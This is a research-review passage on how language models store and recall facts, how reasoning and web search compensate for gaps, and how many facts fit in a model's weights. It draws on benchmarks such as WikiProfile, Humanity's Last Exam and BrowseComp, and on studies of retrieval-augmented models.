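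Models also seem to miss rare facts mostly because they fail to recall them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning. Multiplying the two rates gives direct recall of about 60% of all rare facts and 84% of all popular ones. If the model had encoded rare facts at the same rate as popular ones, that 24-point gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points.

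Reverse questions are harder too. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Other researchers had already found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails when asked what B is, a weakness known as the reversal curse. In multiple-choice form, though, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions and only fail to recall it.

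The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but it may be stored in only one direction. A model given four bands to choose from can check who played bass in each one, which requires only the link from band to bassist.

### How reasoning helps a model remember

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

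It is surprising that reasoning helps here, since naming a band's bassist involves nothing to work out. To find out why it does, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation itself. But on the same benchmark, repeating the sentence beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse, and no amount of repetition matched real reasoning.

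Most of the rest comes from the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k (the same measure as pass@4, but with *k* attempts). Recalling related facts apparently makes the right one easier to recall. The same process can also mislead the model, since answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts.

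If recall is a skill, training might improve it. Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* by using reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on closed-book questions from TriviaQA. The model made several attempts at each question, and training strengthened the attempts that scored best. A second model extracted the final answer from each response, and Ma and Hewitt compared that answer with the key.

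| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% | 9.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% | 4.2 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% | 2.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% | 0.6 |

Some of the gain on TriviaQA may come from answers the model learned from the training questions, because they overlap with the test questions. The other three tests are better evidence of improved recall, but their gains are modest, and the change on SimpleQA isn't statistically significant. A model with 20 billion parameters may have stored few of SimpleQA's obscure facts, in which case better recall could add few correct answers. This explanation is a guess, because Ma and Hewitt didn't test which facts the model had encoded.

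It is also unclear what the model learned. Its reasoning grew only slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and didn't look consistently better to Ma and Hewitt. The trained model often simply named the right answer sooner.

### How much of this depends on the test

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four questions that test knowledge. This is defensible, because one success shows that the fact is stored, while a model that reliably knows a fact should be able to answer different questions about it. These criteria also make recall failures more common than they would be for a user who asks one question.

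With reasoning, GPT-5 passes the direct questions on about 95% of the facts it encodes. The 5% or so that it misses is close to the share of facts it never encoded. So when someone asks a direct question, such as one about the bassist rather than the band, and leaves reasoning on, facts GPT-5 never stored and facts it stored but cannot recall are about equally common.

The encoding test may also count facts a model never stored, because it supplies about 100 words of context. The text about Love and Money mentions Glasgow, 1985 and Friends Again, which could help a model work out the bassist's name from other things it knows. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by turning reasoning off and by having Gemini 2.5 Pro select answers that a reader couldn't guess from the context. Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85% of the facts, so the text rarely reveals the answer to a small model, but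 a large model is better at using hints. Running the test on facts published after a model's training ended would check this directly. The model can't have stored those facts, so its pass rate would show how often the context is enough.

The choice of facts is a bigger limitation. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia because they wanted facts that models had probably encoded, so the 95–98% figure doesn't estimate how much a model has stored about tax rules or software versions. With reasoning, GPT-5 knew 84% of the WikiProfile facts but correctly answered only 39% of the questions on AA-Omniscience. Many of its errors on AA-Omniscience could involve facts it never stored. Running the encoding test on the publications behind those questions would show how many.

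Whether a model has stored a fact may also depend on the kind of question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), an analysis of models' internal workings, concludes that models organize stored facts at least partly by the format of the task. If so, a model might use one set of weights to complete a sentence and another to answer a question. Some apparent failures to recall a fact would then occur because the model stored it for one format but never for the other.

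### Right answers marked wrong

Before looking for missing knowledge, a tester should check that the answers marked wrong are actually incorrect. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who owns a Paris metro station. A model may answer "RATP Group" when the answer key has the company's full French name, and a test that requires an exact match will mark that answer wrong.

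They got around this by restricting models to names from a fixed list. At each step, the model could choose only a fragment that continued one of those names. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, improved from 32.3% to 46.0% on F1, a score that balances wrong answers against missing ones. But the list for each question contained only answers of the right type, such as possible owners, which also gave the model a hint. With a list of 3.6 million names for every question, the score was 35.8%, so only about 3.5 points of the 13.7-point gain remained without the hint. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 8.3 points of a 12.2-point gain remained.

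The marking method can affect a model's score more than training does. Before Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 36.5% on TriviaQA when its answers had to match the answer key exactly, and 60.1% when a second model first extracted the answers from its responses. Training raised the exact-match score by 27.1 points, almost three times the gain measured with extraction, so much of the apparent improvement came from learning to answer in the expected form.

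Using a language model as the grader removes most of these errors. In a sample of 4,160 answers from WikiProfile, graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 98.2% of the time. Some strictness is deliberate. For example, AA-Omniscience counts "1.5" as wrong if the answer key gives the software version as "1.5.0".

### Rare facts with more than one account

An answer key that accepts only one answer can also hide what a model knows when sources disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a closed-book test of 1,094 questions that sources answer differently. One asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Pan and colleagues drew the questions from web pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard, and kept a question only if authoritative sources elsewhere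 supported each answer.

A response is complete if it gives every accepted answer and no wrong ones, partial if it gives only some of them, and failed if it gives none or includes a wrong one. Among 32 models, Kimi K3 did best, with 52.4% of its responses complete, 45.3% partial and 2.4% failed. An ordinary benchmark with one accepted answer per question would score many of the partial responses as fully right or fully wrong, depending on which answer it accepted.

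The low failure rate suggests that leading models can recall something about most facts of this kind, even outside Wikipedia's opening paragraphs. It is weaker evidence than it seems that models store nearly all of these facts, because Pan and colleagues accepted Wikipedia as an authoritative source, and a model is more likely to match either of two acceptable answers than a single one.

A model that gives only one of two accounts may still have the other in its weights. In two cases that Pan and colleagues examined, a model gave both accounts when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it treated one as the consensus and left out the other. Exposure in training probably matters too. Models gave complete answers more often when more documents in a public collection of web text supported the less common account. That collection is only a stand-in for the models' training data,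 which developers generally don't disclose.

### What each error means for scaling, reasoning and search

| Kind of error | Larger models and more training data | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact never stored | Help if the training text contains the fact | Rarely helps, and may produce a convincing guess | Helps if the model finds a page with the fact |
| Fact stored but not recalled | Larger models recalled more in the Gemma 3 family | Recovered 40–65% in models trained to reason | Helps, because the model can read the answer |
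| Right answer marked wrong | May raise the score without adding knowledge | Has no reliable effect | May raise the score if the model copies the key's wording |
| Only one of several accounts given | Help, but leave many answers partial | Helps many larger models and slightly hurt two small ones | Can find the other account if the model looks for it |

The entry on scaling and recall differs from Google's own interpretation of the study. Google's article about it, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), suggests that further gains may come less from scaling than from better use of what models already store, because larger Gemma 3 models have far fewer encoding failures while recall failures remain common. But a larger model has more encoded facts that it could fail to recall. Larger Gemma 3 models also directly recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded, rising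 from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion.

The leading models already store almost all familiar Wikipedia facts, so scaling can add few more. It could still add many in specialized fields, where nobody has measured storage in the same way. Either better storage or better recall could explain the rise in AA-Omniscience accuracy from 39% to 68%, so we can't tell from it which one will drive the next gains.

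Reasoning takes time and money, and it works less well in models not specially trained for it. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the larger Gemma 3 models to think step by step, the models more often got a fact right at least once in eight attempts but less often got it right consistently.

Search can fix both missing and unrecalled facts, so a tester can't tell from the gain which kind the model had. To help separate them, the tester can regrade the closed-book misses by hand, then repeat those questions with reasoning on, and finally supply the source text up to the point where the answer appears. If the model still fails with that text, the fact is probably not in its weights, and the model will need to search for it or learn it in further training. Running all of WikiProfile on a leading model costs about $500, and leaving out the multiple-choice questions or asking each question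 fewer times makes it considerably cheaper.

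## Testing whether stored knowledge still limits a model that can search

Search can supply facts that a model never stored or can't recall, so developers could in principle store fewer facts in the weights. Some researchers want them to. Others expect that a model with little stored knowledge would search badly or fail to detect when it needed to search.

### The "cognitive core" and its critics

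In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for storing less knowledge in models. He thinks pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a model with facts, and it builds the procedures the model uses to solve problems and learn from the text in its context window. He would keep the procedures, which he calls the cognitive core, and remove much of the knowledge. He suspects that the knowledge does some harm, because models rely on it too much and do badly on anything unlike the internet text they were trained on. In a post that appears in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes the goal as a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

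But Karpathy told Patel that a model still needs some knowledge, because one that looks up everything can't think in its head. He would keep a basic curriculum and drop the esoteric facts. He was also talking about models 20 years away, when he imagined having a productive conversation with a billion-parameter model that is aware of what it doesn't know.

There is also a practical argument for having models look facts up instead of storing them. A large model runs every word through weights that store facts such as the order of the kings of England, even when the user only wants to know which email is most important. A small model that looked up such facts when necessary could run on a phone. Goedecke makes this argument in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* but doubts that the idea will fully work, because people learn methods of reasoning from concrete examples, and a model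 that loses the examples may lose the methods too. The worry is reasonable, but Goedecke offers no experiment to support it.

Jackson and colleagues call stored knowledge "a prerequisite for" using tools well. They argue that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a request before it can write a good query, and that a model that knows more needs fewer slow searches. They illustrate this with a single chat, which doesn't show how often such problems occur. In July 2026 the AI researcher Maksym Andriushchenko argued that stored knowledge also matters because a model can't search for every statement in a long answer.

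These arguments depend on separate claims about what stored knowledge does for a model that can search, and some of those claims have much better evidence than others.

### Knowing what to search for

Suppose a doctor asks a model for "the latest MS guidance" in a conversation about heart valves. MS usually means multiple sclerosis, but in cardiology it means mitral stenosis, a narrowed valve. A model that knows both meanings will search for mitral stenosis. If it knows only the common meaning, its search will return authoritative pages about multiple sclerosis, and nothing in them will show that the doctor meant a different disease.

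Search can fill this kind of gap if the model suspects it exists. One extra query about the abbreviation would turn up the second meaning, but a model that doesn't notice the gap will give a wrong answer.

The best evidence on this claim is the drop in scores from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp. For most models, remembering complete answers couldn't explain the whole drop. Partial knowledge that helps a model choose its first queries may explain some of the rest. *LiveBrowseComp* also reports that after a failed search, agents often just rephrased the query. That is consistent with a model running out of candidates, but also with poor search habits.

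A tester can check whether missing knowledge limits a model's searches by adding a page of background to the prompt, such as a glossary or a list of plausible candidates, that leaves out the answer and any document containing it. If the search score rises, the model lacked knowledge it needed for searching. A control run with a page of unrelated text would show whether the longer prompt alone changed the score.

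### Understanding what the search returns

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is the best-known example of people failing even with web access. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get only 34% with web access.

Each question has four options, so guessing alone would earn 25%. If a person knows or finds the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, the expected score is

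k + (1 − k) / 4.

A score of 34% then corresponds to a *k* of 12%, and 65% to a *k* of 53%. By this estimate, the non-experts could work out about one question in eight, even with web access.

Someone with no training in organic chemistry who looks up an unfamiliar reaction finds a page full of other unfamiliar terms. Each term has its own page, but none of those pages explains which terms matter for the question.

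But the question writers set out to defeat web searches, so GPQA can't show how common search-resistant questions are in ordinary work. The non-experts also lacked both facts and practice in solving that kind of problem. And a model can read in minutes what would take a person weeks, so the human result is a weak guide to what a search agent could learn while answering a question.

GPQA is no longer much use for testing this on leading models. On its hardest 198 questions, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 96.0% for that model and 93.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, so search could add only a few points. A tester could learn more by taking the questions a weaker model misses and running them again, first with search and then with the relevant textbook chapter in the prompt. If the chapter helps and search doesn't, the model can learn from a good explanation but fails to find one. If neither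 helps, it lacks background or reasoning ability that a single chapter can't supply.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions designed to resist quick internet searches. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that tools added 5.8 points to pass@4 for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. On BrowseComp, tools added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5.

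Developers' own figures from 2026 are mostly similar. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. R&D World (2026) collected the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from their developers' documents, and DeepSeek's come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of missed questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
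| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 0.18 |

With search, OpenAI's models correctly answered 84% to 91% of the SimpleQA questions they had missed without it. Weak searching can't explain the difference between OpenAI's models and Claude models, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score about 84% on BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark.

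Even these small gains may come partly from calculation rather than search, because the tools in Anthropic's tests also included code execution. To guard against leaked answers, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model had retrieved it from a source about the exam. The models could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, which may have lowered the scores slightly because a model that remembered where a useful page was couldn't go straight to it.

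DeepSeek's model is the exception. Without tools, it scored within 1.3 points of GPT-5.5, but it gained 6.5 points more from tools than GPT-5.5 did. Tools also cut its gap to Claude Fable 5.1 from 18.2 points to 5.0. Supporters of a cognitive core would hope for this pattern, in which tools make up for most of what a model lacks. But DeepSeek's model card doesn't say which tools the model had, so calculation could account for much of the gain.

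The Claude scores with tools have also levelled off. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to R&D World. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.1 points higher without tools but only 0.3 points higher with them. The newer model seems to answer some questions on its own that the older one needed tools for, but with tools both reach about the same score. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. If a fifth of the answer key were wrong, no model could be expected to exceed 80%, and Claude Fable 5.1's improvement with tools would be 0.21 of the possible gain instead of 0.10.

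A small gain from tools doesn't by itself show that stored knowledge limits a model, because the model may already have every fact it needs and fail at the reasoning. Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Running a model on both halves with and without search would help separate the two problems. If search adds little even on the knowledge half, either the facts are hard to find or the model can't use them without background knowledge it lacks.

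Stored knowledge may still limit how well a model with search tools does on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of web search, and beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics. But on Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI reports that it scores 57.2% with tools, which is lower than Claude Fable 5.1's score without them. This is weak evidence, because differences between the two companies' test set-ups could explain some of the gap and OpenAI published no score without tools.

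### Noticing a wrong answer

A model that is confidently wrong has no reason to search. Jackson and colleagues point out that such models call tools when they don't need them and skip them when they do. Their own results suggest that the ability to judge when a tool is needed is distinct from having a lot of knowledge.

In their tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, against 39% and 81% for GPT-5. Out of 100 questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku was wrong on about 22 and gave no full answer to 62, while GPT-5 was wrong on about 49 and gave no full answer to 12. If each model searched only where it would otherwise give no full answer, and 85% of searches succeeded, Claude 4.5 Haiku would end up with about 69 right answers and GPT-5 with about 49, even though Claude 4.5 Haiku got less than half as many right without search.

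The advantage disappears if both models search on every question, because GPT-5 then also checks the answers it is confident but wrong about. A model's ability to detect its own mistakes matters most when searching every time would be too slow or expensive. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit work with tools, which is a substantial concession to Karpathy's side.

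Models also do not reliably get better at noticing gaps in their knowledge as they learn more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 72.6% of the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to get right, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. This hallucination rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest on the current version of the benchmark. The large differences between leading models suggest that developers can train a model to recognize what it doesn't know without first teaching it the missing facts.

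Stored knowledge is more clearly useful when a retrieved page contains an error. If a website misplaces the decimal point in a drug dose, a model that has learned the usual range can spot the mistake, but one that hasn't will copy it. Having the knowledge isn't enough, though, since DeepSeek-R1 could answer many SealQA questions from stored knowledge and still abandoned those answers when poor search results contradicted them.

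### Facts nobody thought to look up

A person asks for a week of lunch recipes and mentions in passing that they take warfarin, a blood thinner. Foods rich in vitamin K, such as kale, can weaken the drug's effect. The person doesn't ask about interactions, so nothing prompts a model to search for them unless it already connects warfarin with diet. If it does, it will mention the interaction and can search for the details.

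Andriushchenko's argument about long answers overlaps with this but isn't the same. A model can't search before every statement it writes, but it can write the answer first and check each statement afterwards, much as o3 did when it graded long answers for OpenAI. Checking afterwards would catch many false statements, which are still common when models can search, with error rates above 30% on HalluHard. It wouldn't catch omissions such as the missing warning about kale, because the answer contains no statement to check.

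For this reason, stored knowledge is probably hardest to replace with search when the error is an omission. This claim also has the least evidence. Closed-book benchmarks contain direct questions about the fact, and search benchmarks make it clear that there is something to find, so neither measures whether a model recalls a relevant fact unprompted.

Such a test wouldn't be hard to build. Each request would contain a detail that matters for a reason the user doesn't mention, and the grader would check whether the answer took account of it. Every model would be tested under three conditions: closed-book, with optional search, and with a short document explaining why the detail matters. If a model uses the document when given it but never searches for that information itself, it could handle the task and lacked only the knowledge that would have prompted it to search. Some requests should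 also include details that don't matter, so that a model can't score well by attaching warnings to everything.

### The cost of looking things up

Jackson and colleagues say that stored knowledge saves time and money by avoiding searches, whereas Goedecke says that adding a brief summary from a search is far cheaper than using a model large enough to know the facts already. Both can be right, because a large model's size adds to the cost of every word it writes, while a small model's searches add a cost each time it looks something up.

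OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that GPT-6 Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes, so writing an answer of 1,500 tokens costs 7.5 cents. If the answer contains 40 factual statements and the model runs one search for each, it makes 40 searches. If each search returns five passages of about 500 tokens, the model reads about 100,000 more tokens, which cost about another dollar. Looking up every statement therefore makes the answer about 14 times as expensive.

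Now suppose a small model charges a tenth as much. It can write the same answer for 0.75 cents and read the results of one search for 0.25 cents. It stays cheaper than GPT-6 Astra answering from memory as long as it makes fewer than

(7.5 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 27

searches. With all 40, it costs 10.75 cents. If the search engine also charges one cent per query, the limit falls to about five searches.

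These figures leave out reasoning, the search queries, and the earlier results an agent may reread at each step, all of which would make searching less efficient. They also leave out waiting time, and 40 searches in a row at two seconds each would add 80 seconds. A small model that looks things up is therefore efficient for sorting email but inefficient for writing a detailed briefing, unless it can reuse one page for many statements.

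### Taking the knowledge out

The models compared so far differ in many ways besides what they know. A cleaner test is to remove knowledge from one of two identical models, then give both the same documents.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* describes the most direct test. The researchers replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with labels such as PERSON184, but left dates and numbers in. Each entity kept the same label throughout a document but not across documents, so a model could follow a story without learning anything about the real person. For each model trained this way, the researchers trained an ordinary one with the same design and amount of data, then fine-tuned both on each test's training questions. Before the anonymized model answered a question, software replaced the names in the question and documents with labels. It then restored the names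 in the answer.

In one experiment, the ordinary and anonymized versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model could both search Wikipedia. The table gives the ordinary model's result first. FEVER tests fact-checking.

| Test | Score | Questions searched | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2 → 44.9 | 41% → 56% | 21.5% → 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 → 61.7 | 38% → 49% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
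| FEVER | 80.6 → 84.8 | 34% → 47% | 14.9% → 8.6% |

The model with almost no stored facts searched more often, scored higher and made fewer unsupported claims. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was also smaller on questions with supporting text, at 0.083 instead of 0.115. These results agree with Karpathy's suspicion that stored knowledge can hinder a model.

However, some of the scores are hard to explain. On TriviaQA, the anonymized model searched on 49% of the questions but scored 61.7. A model that knows almost nothing should fail nearly every question it doesn't search, which would keep its score below about 50. The scoring may give partial credit or leave out questions that the model declined. When the researchers supplied passages directly, the anonymized model also scored 62.7 on questions where those passages didn't include the gold document. Its advantage over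 the ordinary model is probably real, because it appears in test after test, but the scores are not a reliable measure of the share of questions that search answered.

The experiment is also weak evidence about leading models. The ordinary model in the table had trained on only 10 billion tokens and answered 27.3% of the questions on one closed-book test, so it had little knowledge to lose. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which encode at least 95% of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, would lose far more. The researchers also removed only names, so the anonymized model still learned what a bassist, a treaty or an infection is. Its success supports Karpathy's moderate version, in which the model keeps basic general knowledge. Finally, the test questions contained the names to search for, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have known where to start on a benchmark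 like BrowseComp.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed a subject, rather than names, from the pretraining data. It filtered out text about biological hazards to make models with public weights safer. The resulting models knew little about those hazards but did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They could still use information about the hazards when it was in the prompt, so filtering is a weaker safeguard once a model can search. The result also suggests that a model can understand text about a narrow subject it wasn't trained on if its training covered the surrounding field. Testing filtered and unfiltered models with search on and off would show how much of the lost ability a filtered model can recover when it has to find the documents itself.

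### Which tasks still need stored knowledge

Stored knowledge no longer limits a model with search much on short questions that have one findable answer. A model that can detect when it lacks an answer can look it up, and the choice between a large model and a small one depends mainly on cost and speed.

Work on supplied documents, such as a company's contracts or manuals, depends on understanding the field but little on stored facts about particular people and places. Someone choosing a model for this work should test it on the documents themselves and pay more attention to unsupported claims in its answers than to its closed-book scores.

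Partial knowledge helps a model decide where to begin a long search for something obscure. A model without it may still succeed, but it will probably need more searches, so a tight search limit will hurt it more.

Expert problems are harder to judge. Search helps leading models answer only a small share of the Humanity's Last Exam questions they otherwise miss. Nobody has yet shown how many of the remaining misses come from missing knowledge rather than faulty reasoning or a faulty answer key, so it would be a mistake to assume that search will make up for a weak closed-book score in a specialized field.

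Advice, planning and other open-ended work probably depend most on stored knowledge, because the user often doesn't know which facts matter and so can't tell the model to look for them. A good score on a search benchmark is weak evidence that a model can do such work well, because every question specifies what to find.

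## Estimating how much model size retrieval can replace

A developer who wants a model to answer questions about a million people can train the facts into its weights or keep them in a collection that the model searches. Storing facts in the weights takes memory and training time, while a collection takes disk space and requires the model to fetch and read facts for every question. Searching can allow the model to be smaller, and how much smaller depends first on how many facts the weights could have held.

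### How many facts fit in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training models on invented facts. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and turned these facts into short biographies with varied wording. They chose the values at random, so a model couldn't work them out from anything else. From a model's accuracy they could then calculate the least information it must have stored. When training showed each fact about 1,000 times, models held about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their shape. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.)

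At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters holds

8,000,000,000 × 2 = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes.

This is extrapolated from experiments on models with fewer than a billion parameters. The number of facts that fit in 2 gigabytes depends on how hard each one is to guess. A fact with *V* equally likely values takes log₂ *V* bits, so a birth date with 16,800 possible values takes 14 bits and a birthplace with seven takes 2.8. If the average is 8 bits, about 2 billion facts fit. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a 7-billion-parameter model.

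In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random text. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, an article about the study, describes this text as strings of 64 random tokens. Nobody can predict a random string, so if a trained model can encode one in fewer bits than a model that was not trained on it, the trained model must have memorized some of the string. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

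The two figures probably differ because the tasks differ. Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about exact strings. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the values of facts, which the model must link to the right person across many wordings and give when asked a question. Their figure of 2 bits per parameter is better for estimating how many questions a model could answer. Neither figure is universal, though. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels instead of random text and finds about 0.8 bits per parameter in very small models.

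Models trained in the ordinary way also store well under 2 bits per parameter. The table applies Allen-Zhu and Li's results to a model with 8 billion parameters. "Junk" is text with nothing worth learning, mixed with useful text at a ratio of seven to one.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 2 GB |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then compressed to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 0.7 GB |
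| 100 exposures | 1 | 1 GB |
| 100 exposures, with junk | about 0.05 | 0.05 GB |
| 100 exposures, with junk, useful text marked by a special token | about 0.5 | 0.5 GB |

At 2 bits per parameter, Gemma 3 27B has room for 54 billion bits, nearly four times the estimate for Wikipedia and the textbooks. Yet it failed to store nearly a quarter of the Wikipedia facts in WikiProfile. Dividing the number of bits a model needs to store by 2 therefore gives the minimum number of parameters, but it doesn't predict what a model of that size will know.

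Weights are still a compact way to store facts. The 20.5 billion words of Wikipedia and textbooks take up roughly 120 gigabytes as plain text, at six bytes a word. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 7 gigabytes when its weights are compressed to 8 bits each, which Allen-Zhu and Li found does not reduce capacity. *NanoKnow* describes a search index that takes up 326 gigabytes for 97 million web documents. But an index can be stored on a cheap disk, while the weights need fast memory whenever the model runs.

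Mixture-of-experts models need less computation than ordinary models of the same size because they use only some of their weights for each word. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 groups of weights that used 8.8% of its weights at a time, and its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total number of weights. A developer can therefore make a model store more facts without adding much computation per word, although the extra weights still need memory.

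### What the theory of tool use proves

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that memorizes a database with one that learns to query it. Each fact in the database has a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person's name, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model counts as having learned the task only if it answers every question about the database correctly.

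Their lower bound on the size of a memorizing model comes from counting. If two databases differ in even one fact, no single setting of the weights can answer correctly for both. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) settings, and there must be at least as many settings as possible databases. For *N* names, and *V*ₐ possible values for attribute *a*, this gives

P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ,

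where the sum runs over the attributes. In their experiments each person has a birthplace, birth date, address and occupation, with 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values. That comes to about 31 bits per person. A million people therefore need 31 million bits, or about 16 million parameters if *b* is 2. Twice as many people need twice as many parameters.

The upper bound for a model with a database comes from describing a network that can answer the questions. The network identifies which attribute a question asks about, writes the matching query, copies the name from the question into it, and copies the returned value into the answer. This takes at most eight layers, and the number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes. The parameter count doesn't depend on the number of people, because the network stores nothing about them.

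Houliston and colleagues then trained small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest that could recall 95% of the facts. Memorizing models needed about 8.1 more parameters for each additional fact. Since a fact in this dataset averages 7.8 bits, they stored a little under 1 bit per parameter, about half the best rate Allen-Zhu and Li found. For models with the database, the required size stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. Models trained on fewer facts memorized the answers even though they could look them up, and they did badly on a new database. They learned to query only when the training data had enough variety.

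Houliston and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on as many as 50,000 invented facts. The models that memorized these facts got worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible end to a passage, and the smaller ones declined most. Models trained to use the database instead kept almost all their ability and learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps.

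In a talk with the same title as the paper, Odonnat (2026) draws the lesson "Better to learn to use tools than to memorize facts." That follows for the task in the proof, but the task leaves out most of what makes search hard. The database is complete and correct, a properly written query always returns the right value, and the question always contains the name to look up. Web search guarantees none of this, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how small a search agent could be. The upper bound also proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it.

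The lower bound is limited because it assumes that any combination of values is possible. Real facts are related, and a model can save space by learning how they are related. When Houliston and colleagues made members of a family more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, the memorizing models needed fewer parameters.

### RETRO, Atlas and MassiveDS

Between 2022 and 2024, three projects tried to measure the saving on real text. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind built RETRO, which looks up similar passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens as it writes. With 7.5 billion parameters, it predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that retrieval lets a model match one 25 times as large. But the comparison measured only text prediction, and finding a passage that nearly repeats the next sentence helps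 more with predicting text than with answering questions.

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues tested question answering directly with Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that searches for passages before it answers. After training on only 64 example questions, Atlas scored just over 42% on Natural Questions, about 3 points more than a model without retrieval that had 540 billion parameters, about 50 times as many.

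Shao, He and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the collection instead. Their collection, MassiveDS, contains 1.4 trillion tokens, and models kept getting better at predicting text and at several other tasks as they searched more of it. On questions that depend on knowledge, a smaller model with the large collection beat a larger model without one.

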